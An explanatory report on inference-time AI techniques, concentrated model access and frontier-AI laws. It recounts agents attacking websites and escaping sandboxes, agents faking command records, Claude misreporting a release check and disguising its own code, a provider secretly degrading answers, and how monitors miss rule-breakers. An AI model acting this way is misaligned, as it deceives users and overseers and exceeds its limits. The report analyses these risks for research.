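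The agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours, or about five a minute each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Some impersonated Epoch AI staff, and some tried to break into the site. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but several agents found ways back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

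Trajectory Labs accepted that it should have asked Epoch AI for permission and added more protection. Its agents had also exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, as OpenAI's agents had. OpenAI had published its report on that weakness almost two months earlier. A small team can learn from a provider's published mistakes, but only if someone on the team reads the report and checks for the same weakness.

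Providers do more total harm if they run a hundred times as many agents at the same failure rate. But if a hundred small teams do the same work, the expected number of breakouts stays the same, and each team has to discover and correct its own mistakes. Spreading development among outsiders reduces the risk only if they contain their systems better or work on tasks where a breakout could do little damage.

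### Readable reasoning

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their reasoning in ordinary language, so METR could reconstruct why they did it. The traces showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. The commands alone would have shown what the agents did, but much less about why.

Command records can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases METR saw were small. An investigator who has both the reasoning and the actions can compare them.

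Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the general case for monitoring a model's written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an appeal by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of its reasoning on hard tasks therefore has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it.

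Korbak and colleagues warned that the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning is fragile. A model can leave out part of its reasoning, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer may let the text drift from readable language. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

A developer can also damage monitorability by rewarding the reasoning itself. If a grader penalises traces that mention cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces during some reinforcement learning, and published an investigation of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A small team that trains a model on the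 model's own successful attempts could make the same mistake and would be less likely to notice.

Even clear reasoning may be too long for people to read. Sixty-four attempts at a single task, at 100,000 tokens each, contain about 4.8 million English words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 320 hours, or eight working weeks. METR had to give much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. An inference-time technique that multiplies the amount of reasoning therefore needs an automatic monitor, and someone has to measure how often that monitor is wrong.

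### Reasoning without text

Some researchers want models to reason without writing text. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it can carry at most about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and choosing a token discards most of them. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta fed that internal state straight back into the model as its next input, so the model could take several steps of reasoning before writing a word.

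*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly. Users can scale inference by choosing more passes, which improves results on some reasoning tests but produces no extra text for a monitor to read. The largely academic group published the weights, so the technique is available to everyone.

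The Tiny Recursive Model, the small network from ARC Prize's 2025 contest, also improves its answers without written reasoning. It can only solve puzzles, so being less able to monitor it hardly matters. The same design in an agent with internet access would remove the evidence that METR relied on.

Frontier models may also become harder to monitor even while they still write their reasoning down. OpenAI reported this problem with GPT-6 Astra and warns that more capable systems in general "can become harder to monitor". Its plan after the July incident relies partly on expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, so any decline in readability is more serious.

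Competition makes the problem worse. If reasoning without text turns out to be cheaper, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable will pay more for the same result. Outsiders can help by running both designs on open-weight models at equal budgets to measure the difference. But they can also discover a technique that persuades developers to give up readability.

### Should the builder publish the recipe?

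A scaffold's recipe spreads freely once people know it, as happened when Strands Agents built the Duke University team's log into its own harness.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing knowledge of what existing systems can do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment. He especially wanted to share knowledge about agents built from language models, including test tasks, results and details of agent design. He would also share details that slightly improve on the best existing agents if they are hard to separate from the results.

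He argues, in part, that people prepare better when they understand what AI can do. If OpenAI alone had known about the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, everyone else would have underestimated the model.

Christiano also thought that faster progress in such agents might be neutral or even good for safety. A scaffold divides work into steps that people can read, which makes the resulting ability easier to oversee than an equal ability trained into the weights. Some of his readers doubted this because they expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning. The 2026 incidents give these readers some support, since agents with readable reasoning broke into another company and nobody stopped them in time. Still, investigators learned far more than they could have without readable steps.

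A reader can accept the argument about understanding without accepting the one about agents, and would then publish test results freely but be more careful with the code that produced them.

The case for delaying publication is that it can't be undone and that a new method improves models people have already downloaded. The builder also can't test the method on future models, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Secrecy also protects a company's commercial lead, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

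Delay achieves little if others are about to find the same method. Suppose 20 other groups each have a 2% chance per month of discovering and publishing it. The chance that none does within three months is only 30% (0.98^60). This favours short delays with a definite purpose. Software security offers a model, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers before the public. OpenAI did this with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and the maintainers released a corrected version. A better search method has no equivalent fix, but during the delay institutes such as AISI could repeat their tests, and providers could adjust the safeguards on their closed models.

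### One search method, five tests

A university group with downloaded weights could invent a search method for agents in which software makes 32 copies of an agent and its files, then lets them continue separately. After every hundred actions, a scoring model picks the four most promising copies, and the software makes eight new copies of each. All the copies can read and write a shared file of notes.

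To measure the gain, the group should compare the method with 32 independent attempts rather than one. If each copy uses 2 million tokens, a task takes 64 million, which costs $64 at an assumed average price of $1 per million. With 100 tasks and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two methods has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily look like chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and running both methods costs $51,200. A frontier provider could easily afford this, but it could use up a university group's whole budget. The group would also need an institute with private tests to measure the effect on harmful tasks.

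For containment, the group can disconnect its server from the internet and give each task its own store of software packages. The shared notes are a message board by design, so the software should record every message and keep notes from passing between tasks. The group should also let agents report that a task is impossible without losing points, because impossible tasks preceded the trouble at both OpenAI and Trajectory Labs.

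Monitoring a search takes more care than monitoring a single agent, because the search can select for behaviour that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of copies that break a rule, and the software deletes those copies and continues with the rest. If all 32 copies break the rule, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 48% (1 − 0.98^32). If that copy also has a high score, the search will make eight more of it. The group should stop the whole search at the first alarm and have a person investigate. The scoring model should score only the results, so that the search doesn't favour copies whose reasoning merely looks good.

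The group can't withdraw the method after publishing it, whereas a provider that offered it only through its own service could switch it off for every customer in a day. The group could first publish the results and a list of everything that went wrong, then share the code with only AISI and the model's developer for a fixed period, say 60 days, before releasing it to everyone.

Finally, someone outside the group should be able to stop the experiment, rerun a sample of it and publish the findings without the group's approval. A colleague from another university could do this, since a few hundred tasks produce far less material than OpenAI's agents did. If the method searches for mathematical proofs that software can check, the group can meet all these conditions except withdrawal, which matters little in this case. If the agents are learning to break into computer networks, the group should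 build the method with an institute that has the private tests and secure machines the group lacks, and should not release the code until the institute has tested it.

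## What follows when a few providers control access?

A team that rents a closed model depends on the model owner's decisions about who may use it and for what, and on the owner's government. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government both changed the terms for Anthropic's newest models within three days.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to selected partners. Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

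Another safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as work on pre-training, spreading training over many machines, or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage from the system card, the 319-page document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic listed three methods for making the answers less effective: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Outsiders use similar tools to improve a model during use.

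Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could affect a large share of those organisations' traffic. If 0.1% of organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would affect about 30% of theirs (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be smaller if they use Claude more than the average customer, which they probably do.

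A hidden limit can also ruin an experiment. Suppose a researcher compares two harnesses that would each solve 50% of a set of tasks. One of them mentions training code in half the tasks, and the limit cuts its success on those to 30%. The researcher measures 40% for that harness and 50% for the other, and wrongly concludes that the harness with the lower score is worse. If the limit is visible, the researcher can leave the affected tasks out of the comparison.

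### The objections and the apology

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research work without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, however, Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its power to impose the visible filters, even if they frustrated users.

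Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, objected to the attitude behind the limit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes him summarizing Anthropic's message to the public as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to. He argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a competitor could still advance it by using the model to overtake the leader. Outsiders would also struggle to check that the leader kept its promise. Still, Howard had identified a real asymmetry, since Anthropic's staff could use the model for the kind of work the company was limiting for others.

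On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms.

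Anthropic kept the limit itself. In the revised *System Card* (2026), it says it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the classifiers enforce that rule against those most willing to break it.

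A spokesperson gave a further reason in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), saying that the United States and its allies lead in frontier chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers the restriction legitimate even if the motive is partly commercial, and calls only the secrecy a serious mistake. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons for the restriction, so the restriction alone doesn't show which matters more to the company. Exempting competitors with strong safeguards would be some evidence of the safety motive. At launch, Anthropic announced exemptions for vetted cyber defenders and biologists, but none for AI developers.

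### What did Anthropic disclose?

Press accounts of the hidden limit contradict one another, but the two versions of the card settle most of the differences. Anthropic described the limit on page 13 of the card and said there that users would not see it, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers discovered the limit and that the model's documentation did not disclose it. The launch announcement discussed only the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, so a customer who read only the announcement would have had no warning of the limit.

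The original card ruled out passing such requests to a less capable model, although Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Fable 5 silently did so. The fallback to Opus 4.8 came only with the reversal. The hidden limit was in operation for only a few days, but it did launch. Anthropic refers in the revised card to "the version of these safeguards we launched", whereas The Decoder describes the limit as something Anthropic "had planned". Anthropic also writes in the revised card that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

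On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) still presented the hidden version as current, although Anthropic had replaced it on 11 June. Since that change, people who use Claude through its website or apps get an answer from Opus and a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen automatic fallback.

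Anthropic's examples of restricted work don't include scaffolds, search methods or selection rules, and the company expects no effect on the vast majority of AI research. A team that uses Claude to build a harness should therefore rarely run into the restrictions, though a team that uses it to speed up large-scale training might. Anthropic decides what to restrict and can change the restrictions later.

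### The Commerce Department's order

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that both new models were now subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence to give access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

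The letter did not explain the danger in detail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

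On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to support the testing, and computing power for joint research. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

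Anyone who had built a technique around Fable 5 lost access to it without notice for more than two weeks. They could switch to another model, but a harness tuned to one model may work less well with another. People who ran downloaded weights were unaffected, and developers of open-weight models advertised this advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order and promised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order. The order may explain their timing and slogans, but training a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day.

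The order shows that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours, and may do so on little evidence. As of 12 June, Anthropic had received only a verbal account of the evidence. The company said it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Stronger models for selected partners

Anthropic already gave some users access that others did not have. In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. In June, it let these partners move to Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but no cyber safeguards. It also planned to let a small number of biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards.

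In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 was the strongest cyber model the company had ever tested. Both models cost $50 per million output tokens. Which model a customer can use depends on Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic consults the US government on those decisions.

Selective access gives defenders time to fix flaws. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, both widely used free software. Fixes to free software can reach everyone, including people who could never have joined the access programme. R Street, a think tank that opposes heavy restrictions on open models, asks whether limiting one provider's model controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. The delay was short for cyberattacks,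 as Anthropic's own researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Organisations outside the programme have less time to prepare than partners do, and may face the same attackers.

The list of partners also affects who can develop techniques. A university that wants to test a search method for finding software flaws needs a model that will do the work. Without approval, it has to use a weaker closed model or an open-weight one, and its results may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. In September, Anthropic loosened the rules somewhat by allowing some vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1.

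Other conditions became stricter. Anthropic stores every request to Fable 5 and every answer for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, and that Microsoft limits its staff's use of the model because of this data retention. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI would start screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, while Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover.

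### How a lead could grow

A provider can use its new model before anyone else can. If the model speeds up research, the provider builds the next one sooner and again has it first. The limit on using the released model for frontier development adds to this advantage, because competitors can't freely use it for the same work.

In June, the effect still seemed modest. Anthropic reported that its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before release and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and METR's tests were consistent with its conclusion. Anthropic also described some of the model's failures at work, including one case where Claude declared a software release healthy without checking it properly and another where it tried to pass off its own code as a person's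 to avoid a second review.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made this measurement itself, using its own models to rate the work.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The actual speedup could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

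If AI helped the leader work 1.35 times as fast for a year, the leader would do 16.2 months' worth of work. A competitor that started six months behind and got no help from AI would end the year about ten months behind. If both got the same speed-up, the gap would stay at six months' worth of work. The lead grows only if the leader has better AI for research than its competitors, so restrictions on using released models for research matter.

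Ideas also leave a company through publications, departing staff and copying. Anthropic has tried to prevent copying. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. It also accuses Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. If the defences work as well as Anthropic believes, they will test how much open-weight developers depended on copying. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the frontier through 2027, that would suggest their developers can manage without it. A growing gap would be harder to interpret, since tighter chip rules could also cause it.

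Expertise can concentrate in the same way. Researchers who want to study a frontier model's full reasoning, or test a technique on a model before its release, have to work for its owner or be invited in. They learn things there that they may not publish, which gives the next generation of researchers another reason to join them. Outsiders still build excellent techniques, as the teams at Duke and Mila did, but they can't tell which of their discoveries a provider had already made.

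Political decisions can also affect the workforce. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. The June order therefore threatened to shut many of Anthropic's engineers out of the model they had built.

### Unchecked power or easier supervision?

People who fear concentrated control of AI argue that it could let a small group take or keep power illegitimately. Seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, hackers, analysts and officials, whoever controls the systems needs fewer willing people. Their lead in capability may also be secret, so those who would resist don't know what they face. In its safety policy, Anthropic considers whether automated research in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI could quickly upset the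 global balance of power.

Anthropic applied the hidden limit in Fable 5 to a narrow category of work and disclosed it in the card. But a company that can quietly worsen its model's answers about chip design could also worsen the answers given to a commercial rival, a newspaper or a political party, without disclosing it. The victims would have trouble proving it, since models make mistakes anyway. Anthropic says one risk of general release is that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Someone in control of the model could also use it to do this deliberately.

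The opposing argument is that a few large companies are easier to supervise than thousands of independent developers. Inspectors can visit them, as METR's staff did at OpenAI, and a government can order them to stop by letter. A joint pause is also more likely with fewer companies. If each company would accept a pause with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is 73% for three companies (0.9^3) and 4% for thirty (0.9^30). Published weights make a joint pause even less effective.

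This calculation leaves out what the companies and governments want. Three companies that can agree on a pause can also agree on prices, or on rules that keep others out. Their decisions also aren't independent, because they watch one another and each may agree to a pause only if the others do.

A few providers are easier to supervise than many, but this is an advantage only if the supervisor deserves that power. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that it said would permit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that Anthropic sued and won at least one early ruling. In this case, a private company was restraining a government, and the government used its power as a customer to punish the company. If Anthropic had agreed to the terms, the public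 might never have learned of the disagreement.

The two arguments therefore concern different dangers. Central control helps most if the main danger is an accident or an attack by someone outside the large organisations, and least if it is misuse by those organisations or the governments above them. Open weights offer some protection against such misuse by limiting how far the rest of the world can fall behind, but a model four to eight months old protects little if the leader's advantage grows quickly. A publicly funded research service could give outsiders another source of capability.

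### Open weights come from a few suppliers too

Very few organisations can produce strong open-weight models, although anyone can download them. Most of the leading ones come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

Published market shares support the same conclusion, though they measure different things. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, compared with less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The 61% is not a share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines.

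Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report by ATOM showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This share describes what developers build on better than it describes use, because an adaptation that one student uses once counts as much as one with a million users. Still, developers' choices are highly concentrated. If one supplier has 69%, the squares of all the shares add up to at least 0.48 (0.69²), which makes the field at least as concentrated as one with about two equal suppliers.

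Western laboratories also depend on Chinese models. According to Sequoia, they use them as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data, even as American companies complain that Chinese laboratories copy their models.

An article in Lawfare compares this dependence with China's export of cheap telecommunications equipment, which left countries such as Ethiopia reliant on Chinese suppliers. The comparison works for future models and the services around them, but less well for weights that people already have.

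*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a group of companies that NVIDIA published in July, also argued that open weights continue the tradition of open-source software. But users of open-weight models depend more on the original developer. Other programmers can carry on an abandoned open-source program with ordinary computers. If Alibaba stops publishing Qwen, its users can keep adapting the last version, but few of them could afford to train a successor.

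Distribution is concentrated too. Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026. NVIDIA promised to keep the site open, and it has a commercial reason to, but it would then both supply most of the hardware and run the main site for finding models. On personal computers, Ollama and LM Studio have both relied on the free program llama.cpp, so the few people who maintain it influence which new models run well at home. Others may copy and change its code, but that takes skill and time.

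These forms of control differ in what they allow.

| Who has control | Can they cut off current users? | Can they secretly weaken results? | Can they withhold the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier provider | Yes, within hours | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of open weights | No, once people have copies | Only by building in a weakness before release | Yes |
| Hosting company | Yes, but customers can change hosts | Yes, but customers can compare hosts | Only from its own service |
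| Download site | No, but it can stop new downloads | Only by altering files, which users can check against other copies | Only from its own site |

The serious threat to users of open weights is that the next model will be withheld, and this became more likely during 2026. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a 7 July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The think tank attributes this to worry about the models' cyber capabilities. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release.

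By August, a compromise was taking shape. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a system in which companies could freely release models with basic capabilities, would need a security review to release frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. They explain that Beijing would hesitate to go further because open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for.

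Beijing then announced draft export controls in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets them as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The draft could change, and rules that covered only the most dangerous models would not affect most users. But those rules might cover the strongest open-weight models, which keep outsiders within a few months of the frontier.

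Better inference-time techniques could only briefly make up for losing them. A model that falls another year behind would need 15 to about 290 times as much inference to make up the difference, assuming the fifteenfold yearly growth and the exchange rate used earlier for gaps of four to eight months.

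## How do present laws treat open weights and inference compute?

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 applied to two named models. Most standing law on advanced AI instead applies to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. An inference-time technique can make a model much more capable without changing its training compute.

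### Why laws count training compute

For years, models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Ord explains that this let regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. They could regulate a handful of powerful systems and leave most of the industry alone.

A developer also knows roughly how much training compute it will use before it starts. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and lists what a good definition needs. Developers should be able to tell in advance whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute is simple and predictable, but less easy to verify because outsiders usually have to estimate it. A capability test can't give an answer before training, and its result depends on the scaffold and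 token budget. Inference compute is even harder to use as a threshold because it varies by customer and task.

Training compute was already an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute is above the European threshold but below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 performs almost as well, but its estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP is below all of the thresholds.

### Testing Ord's example

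To show how inference scaling could affect these thresholds, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. For that to happen, each tenfold increase in inference has to be worth about 5.6 times more training compute (10^(3/4)), which is within the range of 3 to 10 that he cites. Over four tenfold increases, that range is equivalent to between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 (10^4) times more training compute, so the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP.

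| Increase in inference | Equivalent training compute, low rate | Equivalent training compute, high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

At the high rate, the model needs 10 times more inference to match one at the European threshold and 100 times more to match one at the American threshold. At the low rate, it needs about 125 times more for the European threshold and about 16,000 times more for the American one. Ord's example therefore holds for the European threshold across the whole range, but for the American threshold only if the exchange rate is better than the low rate.

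The gains may also level off early. If they stopped at a hundredfold, the model would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^26, and might not match a model at either threshold. Ord answers that companies are finding ways to scale further, but he compares two different models, o3 and o1-mini, which doesn't show that one model keeps improving over that range.

Cost also limits the problem. A task that normally costs 10 cents would cost $1,000 with 10,000 times as much inference, so the problem mainly concerns people who need only a few tasks done.

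Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also improve with extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds. A threshold can therefore still identify the leading developers. It works much less well for finding every model that could help someone do a particular kind of harm, because the training compute needed to reach that level of ability falls over time. California's legislators chose to target the leading developers. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose serious risks in future and require further legislation.

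Adding inference compute to the threshold would still leave some techniques uncovered. Better context management raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 while reducing the compute it used, so a regulator who measured only compute would have recorded a decrease.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Gomes explains that the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

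The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include test results, autonomy and access to tools, so the Commission could consider whether a model becomes dangerous with a good scaffold. Ord points out that California's law grants no such power.

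Article 53(2) partly exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model above the threshold has the same duties as OpenAI.

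Some leading open-weight models may now be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its much smaller V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is far less likely.

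Someone who modifies a published model can become its provider under the law, but only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes take almost no compute, since a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, because it doesn't change the weights.

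The EU deals with inference compute more directly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to Ord, developers who follow the Code have to account for inference compute when they assess a model. This should discourage them from testing a reasoning model with an unrealistically small compute budget. But it can't make them test techniques that don't exist yet. TTT-Discover, for example, was invented after OpenAI released gpt-oss.

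### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but not the compute for running inference for customers.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Before releasing the model, the developer must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk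 assessments.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights well. But the law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so it probably covers few open-weight models today.

The law also includes a version of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or website that gives the same help, but not to a rival's open-weight model. This avoids part of the problem with successive releases that each look harmless compared with the last.

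New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the Act close to California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators removed the original Act's coverage of models distilled from a frontier model, which had prevented developers from escaping the Act by training a smaller copy. The amended Act defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold alone.

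Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit of large frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as going significantly further than the other states' laws.

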